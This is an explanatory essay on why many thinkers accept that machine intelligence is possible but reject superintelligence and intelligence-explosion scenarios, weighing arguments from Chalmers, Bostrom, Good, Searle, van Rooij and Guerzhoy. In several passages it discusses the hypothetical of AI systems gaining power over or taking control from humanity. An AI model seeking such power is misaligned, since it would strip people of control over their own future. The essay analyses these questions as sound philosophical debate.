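# Accepting that machine intelligence is possible while rejecting superintelligence scenarios

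## What is accepted and what is rejected

Many scientists and philosophers accept that a machine could in principle think as well as a person, but reject superintelligence scenarios. These are forecasts that machines far more capable than any human will arrive, usually soon or suddenly, and transform or endanger humanity.

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is the transcript of a debate in Brooklyn between the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers. Dennett said that conscious artificial intelligence (AI) is possible, because humans are conscious machines with no secret ingredient, and somebody could in principle make such a machine out of other materials. He then added, "but we're not going to see it". Chalmers argued that superintelligence is also possible and put it more than fifty years away. Dennett disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening statement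 and said only that he would put the emphasis elsewhere.

Dennett was talking about consciousness, which is separate from intelligence. Superintelligence is usually defined by what a system can do, and Chalmers raised the possibility, that same evening, of a future full of superintelligent machines that have no experience at all. But someone can take the same position on superintelligence that Dennett took on consciousness, accepting it in principle while rejecting it in fact.

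### Senses of "possible"

The word "possible" covers claims of very different strength. A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is technically feasible and affordable if people could work out how to make it and pay for it. It is likely if it will probably happen, and imminent if it will probably happen within a few years.

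Ordinary examples show the gap at every step. A spaceship that outruns light involves no contradiction, but relativity rules it out. A bridge across the Atlantic, Dennett's example, breaks no law of physics, but he thought nobody would build one in a thousand years because it would be foolish and cost too much. Britain could afford to switch to driving on the right, as Sweden did in 1967, but hardly anyone expects it to. A large earthquake on California's San Andreas fault is close to certain over the next few centuries but very unlikely next week.

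"Possible in principle" means only that something is logically and physically possible. It doesn't indicate cost, date or likelihood, so a person who learns that most experts think superintelligence is possible in principle has learned nothing about whether it will arrive by 2030. It is just as wrong to conclude that something won't happen because it is "merely possible", since everything that has ever happened was once merely possible. The comparison with a bridge across the Atlantic is persuasive because everyone can see the reasons against building one, but in the case of AI those reasons are disputed.

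### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though companies use the term AGI more loosely. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay also describes a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

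Even the plain definition is ambiguous, as *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, explains. If "human-level" means able to replace most people in their jobs, then farm machinery reached it long ago, since almost everyone used to farm. If it means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first such machine will be far better than people at many of those skills and will not look human-level at all. It could also mean competitive with a person on the whole, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. This third meaning is closest to the AI systems of 2026, but it is also the hardest to define.

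The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify because it greatly exceeds human performance in only one domain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, similarly defines it in its petition as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The MIT researcher Max Tegmark gave a more demanding illustration in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describing an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together.

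The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers use "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI improves AI and each improved version does the next round of work, and "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

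Good's passage proves less than "unquestionably" suggests. If a machine is better than every human at designing machines, it can presumably design something better than itself, since humans designed it. That establishes the first round of improvement. Good doesn't say in the passage how large the improvement would be, how long each round would take, or why later gains wouldn't shrink. He also starts from a machine that is already far above us, so his argument doesn't cover the stretch between human-level AI and that point. Chalmers addressed this stretch in the 2019 debate by remarking that such things always get better within a year or two.

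Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good also predicted that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast recorded on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that catalogues failed predictions. The date was wrong, but that does not refute the conditional argument that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

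The fear of machines taking over is older than the explosion argument. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) traces Good's explosion mechanism to 1959 and cites Alan Turing's 1951 statement that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

### The chain of claims

Between the bare possibility of machine intelligence and a catastrophe there are six claims:

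1. Machine intelligence is possible in principle.
2. People will build human-level AI.
3. They will build it soon.
4. Machines will go on to surpass people by a wide margin.
5. This will happen quickly, through self-improvement.
6. The resulting systems will seek or gain power over humanity.

None of these claims follows from the ones above it, because for each there is a coherent history in which all the earlier claims are true and that one is false. A machine that is possible may never be built, like the bridge. If it is going to be built, that may take three hundred years. If it is built in 2030, its successors may level off not far above the best human performance, because some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a ceiling, and others depend on experiments that can't be sped up. Machines may far surpass people, but over a century of ordinary engineering with people in charge throughout.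 Or they may do so within months and still carry on doing the work their owners give them.

Accepting the first claim and rejecting the other five is therefore consistent, but consistency alone does not justify the rejection. Whether it is justified depends on the sceptic's reasons for stopping at one claim and not another. Some reasons would contradict the first claim, such as the view that machines will never surpass people because machines cannot really think. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "responsible AI scepticism" that avoids this contradiction by not assuming that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms no machine could replicate.

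Other writers divide the argument into fewer claims. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, used three: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. They also avoided detailed stories about the future, since a story with many probable steps may itself be improbable. Williams also uses three claims: imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. Because all three include "imminent", a person who doubts only the timing has to reject them all. Making the date a separate claim avoids this problem.

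The claims depend on each other less than a numbered list suggests. The later claims can still be true if the claim about "soon" is false. Humans could also lose control without superintelligence. Dennett's own fear in 2019 was that people would hand major decisions to tools that were neither conscious nor "super", and would lose the skills to do without them. So refuting a claim in the middle of the list does not show that AI is safe.

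### Four ways of rejecting a scenario

People who grant the possibility reject the scenarios by date, by height, by speed or by consequence.

One form of rejection denies only that superintelligence is near. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that AI systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected a full match with human skills to take years, if not decades. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever count as the turning point, and is sure that none will come this decade. Dennett's "not going to see it" is the extreme case, which puts the date at never. This kind of rejection is the easiest to refute, because events can prove the date wrong, as they did when Good's forecast turned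 out to be too early. It is also compatible with worry. Chalmers thought superintelligence was more than fifty years away and still said that people had to think and worry about it.

Some people who reject superintelligence scenarios doubt that a machine could get far above people. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single power that extends from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will pass people in the same sense. The two positions overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests,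 because Pinker could be right that no machine will be omniscient even if machines came to far exceed people in most of the domains that matter.

Rejecting a fast takeoff is different from rejecting a near one. Someone who expects human-level AI next year, but superintelligence only after forty more years of work, rejects a fast takeoff. Someone who expects neither until 2080 and then both within a month rejects a near one. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, introduces a guest essay by the writer Ramez Naam as a case that an intelligence explosion "is not imminent", which could mean either. Williams is more explicit. He sympathises with sceptics who expect self-improvement to be slower than forecast, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual. But he finds none of their arguments decisive, and he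 thinks the best ones don't challenge the forecasters' view of where AI is heading. If he is right, slower progress would give people more time before superintelligence arrives, and the important question is how much more.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, accepts much of the reasoning behind superintelligence scenarios but rejects their predicted consequences. According to Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he compares human extinction through AI to aliens landing tomorrow, which he cannot rule out but sees no reason to plan around. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, offers one ground for this kind of view. It argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to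 cooperate, and that physicists do not run the world. This means that intelligence does not automatically bring power, but AI systems could still gain it, and the essay itself predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else.

Some critics reject nearly everything. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), the machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, the argument that researchers have worked out how the brain operates, can reproduce it in silicon, can copy it without limit, and can pool what the copies learn, which leads to exponential growth. Jordan finds no step of this credible. Even if he is right, his objection does not rule out other routes to superintelligence, such as Good's, which does not depend on copying brains.

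### The dispute in late 2026

By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were talking about the singularity in the present tense. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the end of a product presentation in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and explained in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". In July Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI has reached the threshold where it can improve itself. These are different claims, and Marcus fairly complained in The Week that none of the executives had defined the term. Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to make superintelligence a public subject, was more measured in the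 same article. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared current systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because they cannot keep learning as they work.

The argument about consequences became public in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts with some exasperation that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Jordan told Cerf that such talk is harmless as science fiction but does great harm when it dominates public conversation.

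On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk posted that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote the same day that superintelligence "is arriving". He argued that the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

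NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the sarcastic reply to Musk from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere a person could, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Bostrom's definition counts against Musk here, because even this theorem belongs to a single domain. The definition doesn't support LeCun on how long the other domains will take.

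## Why machine intelligence is thought possible in principle, and what that proves

Most critics of superintelligence scenarios accept the first claim behind them, that machine intelligence is possible in principle. The arguments for this claim differ in how much they prove, and some include a forecast as well as a claim about what is possible.

### The Dartmouth conjecture and functionalism

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. They based the proposal on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They also thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer.

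The Dartmouth conjecture combines two claims. One is that a machine can carry out anything that people can describe precisely enough. Turing supported this in the 1930s by describing a single universal machine that can follow any procedure made up of exact steps. The other claim is that people can break all of intelligence down into such steps, which was a guess about psychology. Even if that guess is right, somebody still has to find the steps, and nobody has written out the ones by which a person gets a joke. Engineers have often managed without such descriptions, because machine learning lets a program acquire a skill from examples. So machine intelligence could be possible even if the conjecture is false.

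Functionalism is the philosophical view that a mind is what its parts do, whatever they are made of. On this view, pain is a state that injury causes and that leads a creature to wince, worry and pull away. An octopus could therefore be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with sorting. Many different procedures can put a list in order, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people can carry them out.

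If functionalism is true, a system with the right organisation would have a mind whether it was made of silicon or water pipes, though nobody expects a mind made of water pipes. It doesn't follow that anyone can discover the right organisation, or that a given material can run it at a useful speed.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out an argument for human-level AI that does not depend on understanding how intelligence works. It proceeds by copying the brain:

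1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

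Chalmers supports the first premise from biology. Every organ appears to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he points out that the argument for machine intelligence doesn't require an ordinary computer. Penrose believes that the brain relies on certain quantum processes, and if it does, engineers could try to build a device that relies on them too. The remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, which holds that something non-physical affects the brain's behaviour and that no artificial system could reproduce its influence. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the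 matter as entirely settled.

The second premise claims more than possibility. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. The first is that a simulation can approximate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and the second is that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The first reason shows only what is possible in principle, not how much computation it would take. An ordinary computer that tracks the complete quantum state of *n* particles, each with two possible states, generally needs about 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Nobody will emulate a brain that way. The argument therefore works only if a coarser simulation, perhaps of cells and their connections, is good enough, which is a question for neuroscience. The second reason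 is an extrapolation from past progress.

The word "capacity" raises a further difficulty. In a footnote, Chalmers explains that people who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He says a lack of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a lack of capacity, and that the choice won't matter much for his purposes. But it matters a great deal to anyone arguing from "possible" to "likely". Suppose that emulating a brain would always cost more than the world could afford. If the shortage counts as an unfavourable circumstance, and so as a defeater, the second premise can still be true, but the conclusion means only that there will be AI unless it is too expensive. If the shortage counts as a lack of capacity, the second premise is false in this case, so defending it requires a forecast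 of costs. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries, lists resource limitations among the defeaters, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but weaker.

In the same reply, Chalmers addresses an objection from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers estimates that by 2100 we will probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are reasonable guesses, but someone could expect the work to take a thousand years without contradicting any law of nature or any of the evidence that the brain is a machine.

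Without the forecast, the emulation argument shows that a physical system can be intelligent, as brains already show, and that no known physics prevents people from making another such system. It leaves open the cost, the date and whether people will use emulation, so it is compatible with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's complaint that nobody knows how to build true AI.

### The evolutionary argument

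Chalmers's second argument starts from the fact that nature has already produced human-level intelligence without a designer:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The argument for the second premise is that evolution has no foresight, so if it can produce intelligence, people who can plan should in principle be able to do so much faster. Aircraft are an encouraging precedent, since they overtook birds in speed within a few decades of the first powered flight. But evolution produced living cells early in the Earth's history, and nobody had built one from scratch when Chalmers was writing.

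The comparison between evolution and engineering depends on how much searching evolution had to do. Evolution tested enormous numbers of animals in a real environment over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can choose better candidates, but they can't test nearly as many. Whether choosing better candidates makes up for testing fewer depends on how rare successful designs are, which can't be inferred from the first premise.

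Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem, an observer selection effect. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰, all intelligent observers who evolved would find that their own planet had produced it. We would therefore observe the same thing whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extraordinary luck. If it required luck, engineers who imitate evolution should expect to fail.

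There are two ways to reduce this worry. One is to look for intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Our planet had to have intelligent humans for us to be here, but it could easily have lacked clever octopuses, so octopuses are evidence that a fair amount of intelligence evolves without great luck. They are weaker evidence about the further step from octopus-level to human-level intelligence. The other way is to use the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There will be more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so our existence is evidence that it does. Philosophers disagree about this assumption. *Introduction* (Awret 2012), which opens the journal issue where the exchange appeared, reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly unlikely to evolve on a planet like Earth.

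Even if the evolution of intelligence was "not exceedingly unlikely", that likelihood is for a whole planet over geological time. It sets only a very loose upper limit on the time and resources needed to produce intelligence, and engineers would have to succeed with a tiny fraction of them. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that worries about complexity and selection effects weaken the argument from evolution, and he made it secondary to the argument from emulation.

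### The Chinese room

Some objections to machine intelligence are really about understanding or consciousness. The best known is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's, but understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer does only what the person in the room does.

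A common reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still understand nothing. Philosophers still argue about this, but the outcome has little bearing on superintelligence, because Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the rulebook also produced better computer chip designs than any human engineer's, the chips would work whether or not anything in the room understood them.

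For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs, he says, would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". Searle's argument doesn't rule out thinking machines. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and denied only that running a program is enough to make a machine think.

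Other critics connect understanding with performance. According to Chalmers's reply, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen feared it would leave out embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared it would leave out culture. If AI performs worse without a body or a culture, engineers have to supply these things. Chalmers replies that they could build robots that live among other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the brain. This would make the task bigger and more expensive, but still possible. If leaving these things out made no difference to performance, the loss might matter morally, but the machine would be just as capable.

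### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* compares this impossibility to that of a perpetual-motion machine, and quotes Smith's view that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. In another University at Buffalo article, Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that no one can engineer a machine to rival a crow's cognitive performance.

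Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument that human beings, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems, and that no model people can create, with or without computers, can capture how such systems behave. Computers can only run models. The environments in which people act are also "non-ergodic", which roughly means that even a very long record of the past is not a representative sample of what will happen next. A machine that learns from such a record will therefore meet situations its training did not prepare it for.

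A model can capture a system's behaviour well enough to be useful without being exact. No model exactly captures a complex system like the weather, yet forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan around. People don't have exact models of their surroundings either. Someone crossing a busy street has a rough sense of what drivers do, and corrects it while walking. Since people are intelligent with only rough models, the impossibility of exact ones is no obstacle to machine intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that machines can't have models as good as ours, which is much harder to prove.

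The achievements of AI systems since 2022 also count against them. Smith had accepted that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but not in open environments. Chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject, and driverless cars carry paying passengers through city traffic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that AI systems' rising scores on prominent benchmarks, or standard tests, are unreliable because the questions leak into the training data, some of the tests are badly built, and companies optimise for them. These are real problems with test scores, but they don't affect every kind of achievement. AI systems have also helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have copied those proofs from their training data. Landgrebe and Smith could classify mathematics as a confined setting with fixed rules, but it is harder to classify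 conversation or traffic that way.

Critics have a stronger case against one argument for machine intelligence, which relies on the universal approximation theorems. According to these theorems, a large enough neural network can approximate any function of a very broad kind as closely as desired. Some people infer that a network can therefore learn whatever the brain does. But the theorems establish only that suitable settings for the network's connections exist, not that anyone can find them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) illustrates the difference with a 1992 theorem of Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any settings would make a tiny network, with two hidden units and one output, classify a given set of examples correctly. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, and most experts believe that none exists.

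Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections. The theorem is about the worst case, in which someone may choose the examples to be as hard as possible, and the examples engineers use are often much easier. The same distinction is central to the most developed argument that human-level AI is possible in principle but out of reach.

### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. They conclude that reproducing it in a computer is possible in principle, but deny that this makes it feasible.

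Their proof concerns how the resources needed for a task grow as the task gets larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³, and intractable otherwise. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. An intractable problem may be easy when *n* is small but quickly become infeasible as *n* grows.

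Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They represent each situation *s* as a string of up to *n* binary digits, and each behaviour as another string. For every situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with behaviours that people might show in them. She has a limit K on the length of the program she can store. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

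Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing at random. If four behaviours are possible and one is human-like, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and Dr Ingenia has to beat that by the margin ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

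Her circumstances are otherwise ideal. Her data contain no errors, she may use any method, including those not yet invented, and a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof links her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone can draw samples from a distribution that pairs strings of *n* binary digits with single digits, 0 or 1. They are promised that either some efficient program of at most a given length always predicts the single digit correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

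The argument then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to this method, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
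5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so it solves Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be intractable. The supposed method therefore cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look impressive but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Building the mind piece by piece won't help, they argue, because a fast way of making the pieces and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole. They accuse AI researchers since the 1950s of assuming that if thought can be explained as computation, people must be able to build a thinking machine. One of their examples is Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create.

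### Guerzhoy's objection and the later exchange

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the second step of the proof and its conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but when they use the learning method on Perfect-vs-Chance, they let D be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. A method could work on human behaviour and still fail on the artificial distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof rules out a method that works on every such distribution, but building a human-like AI doesn't require one.

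Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess, and this structure excludes most of the distributions that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows. The hard distributions include ones based on cryptographic functions, which are designed so that nobody can work out the pattern from examples. They don't show that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

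Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in it depends on D being about people, so "human behaviour" could be replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The argument would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which machines learned to do in 2012. It would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

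This objection succeeds against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. It also undermines the argument from Dr Ingenia's ideal circumstances. Perfect data make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, so the real task could be easier than hers. She also only had to do slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than that. Defenders can answer that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at a particular size doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, it doesn't imply failure at any particular size, including the size of the situations people face.

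Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Someone might yet show that human behaviour contains patterns that no machine could feasibly learn. They would need to define "human-like" precisely enough for a proof and account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at learning some kinds of pattern than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a structure suited to images. An equally suitable structure for human behaviour may or may not exist. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

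In their preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest rely on the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. In the version that a psychology journal published in 2026, "cannot possibly" became "cannot realistically", and the claim covered only reliability across all domains. The revised claim is more cautious but still depends on the disputed step.

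Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If the Earth is a physical system, then a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks that producing such creatures is intractable must therefore accept either that P ≠ NP, the usual assumption behind intractability results, is false, or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption. He acknowledges that a selection effect could explain the unlikely event, which is the same difficulty that Shulman and Bostrom found in the evolutionary argument. Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that evolution did not work by studying samples of human behaviour. But they allowed Dr Ingenia any method, so this reply would limit their conclusion to learning from data and leave other routes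 to human-level AI open.

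## How Bostrom and Chalmers argue from human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if people build a machine as intelligent as a person, machines might not become much more intelligent than that, because technologies sometimes stall. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than in the 1960s. Bostrom and Chalmers wrote the best-known philosophical arguments that machine intelligence would not stall at the human level. Bostrom's is mainly about how fast machines would pass us and what would happen afterwards, while Chalmers's is about whether each generation of machines could design a better one.

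### Bostrom's routes and forms

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. This is true, but the routes could also fail together, since a large enough war would stop research on all of them. Machine intelligence is his main case. Genetic selection would be slower, because it takes effect only after the selected embryos have grown up. He thought that rerunning evolution on a computer was far out of reach, because it would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year, and the fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3 × 10¹⁶.

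A superintelligence could take three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do a year's worth of human thinking in less than an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group of people. A quality superintelligence can think in ways that we can't, however long we take. A dog couldn't learn algebra even in a thousand years, and some ideas may be beyond us in the same way.

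An objection to one form of superintelligence may not apply to the others. For instance, doubting that there are important ideas no human could ever grasp is no reason to doubt that a million well-coordinated copies of a good engineer would outperform any existing company.

Bostrom then compares brains with computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and optical links carry them at the speed of light. The skull limits the brain's size, but a computer can fill a warehouse. People can keep only four or five items in working memory.

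A brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once, so we can't conclude from the speed of a computer's parts that it can think ten million times as fast as a person. Bostrom accepted that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of the computers of the time. He argues that skulls and nerve fibres limit people but not machines.

The advantages in software are easier to see in today's systems. Engineers can edit a program and see the result, which is much harder with a living brain. They can also copy it with everything it has learned, whereas a new person takes about twenty years to raise. AI companies already run many copies of the same model. Bostrom also expected copies to pool what each had learned in the previous hour. AI systems in 2026 don't routinely do this, partly because, as he remarked that year, they cannot keep learning as they work.

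### The formula for takeoff

In Bostrom's account, takeoff starts when a machine matches a typical adult who has access to modern information and tools. It ends when a machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could train experts, negotiate treaties and learn from mistakes during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have to rely almost entirely on preparations they had already made.

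Bostrom admits that history contains no precedent for a fast or moderate takeoff. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. He compares AI progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate" at the station of human-level intelligence.

To analyse the speed of takeoff, Bostrom uses a formula:

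Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit, and it can rise or fall as work proceeds. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy again.

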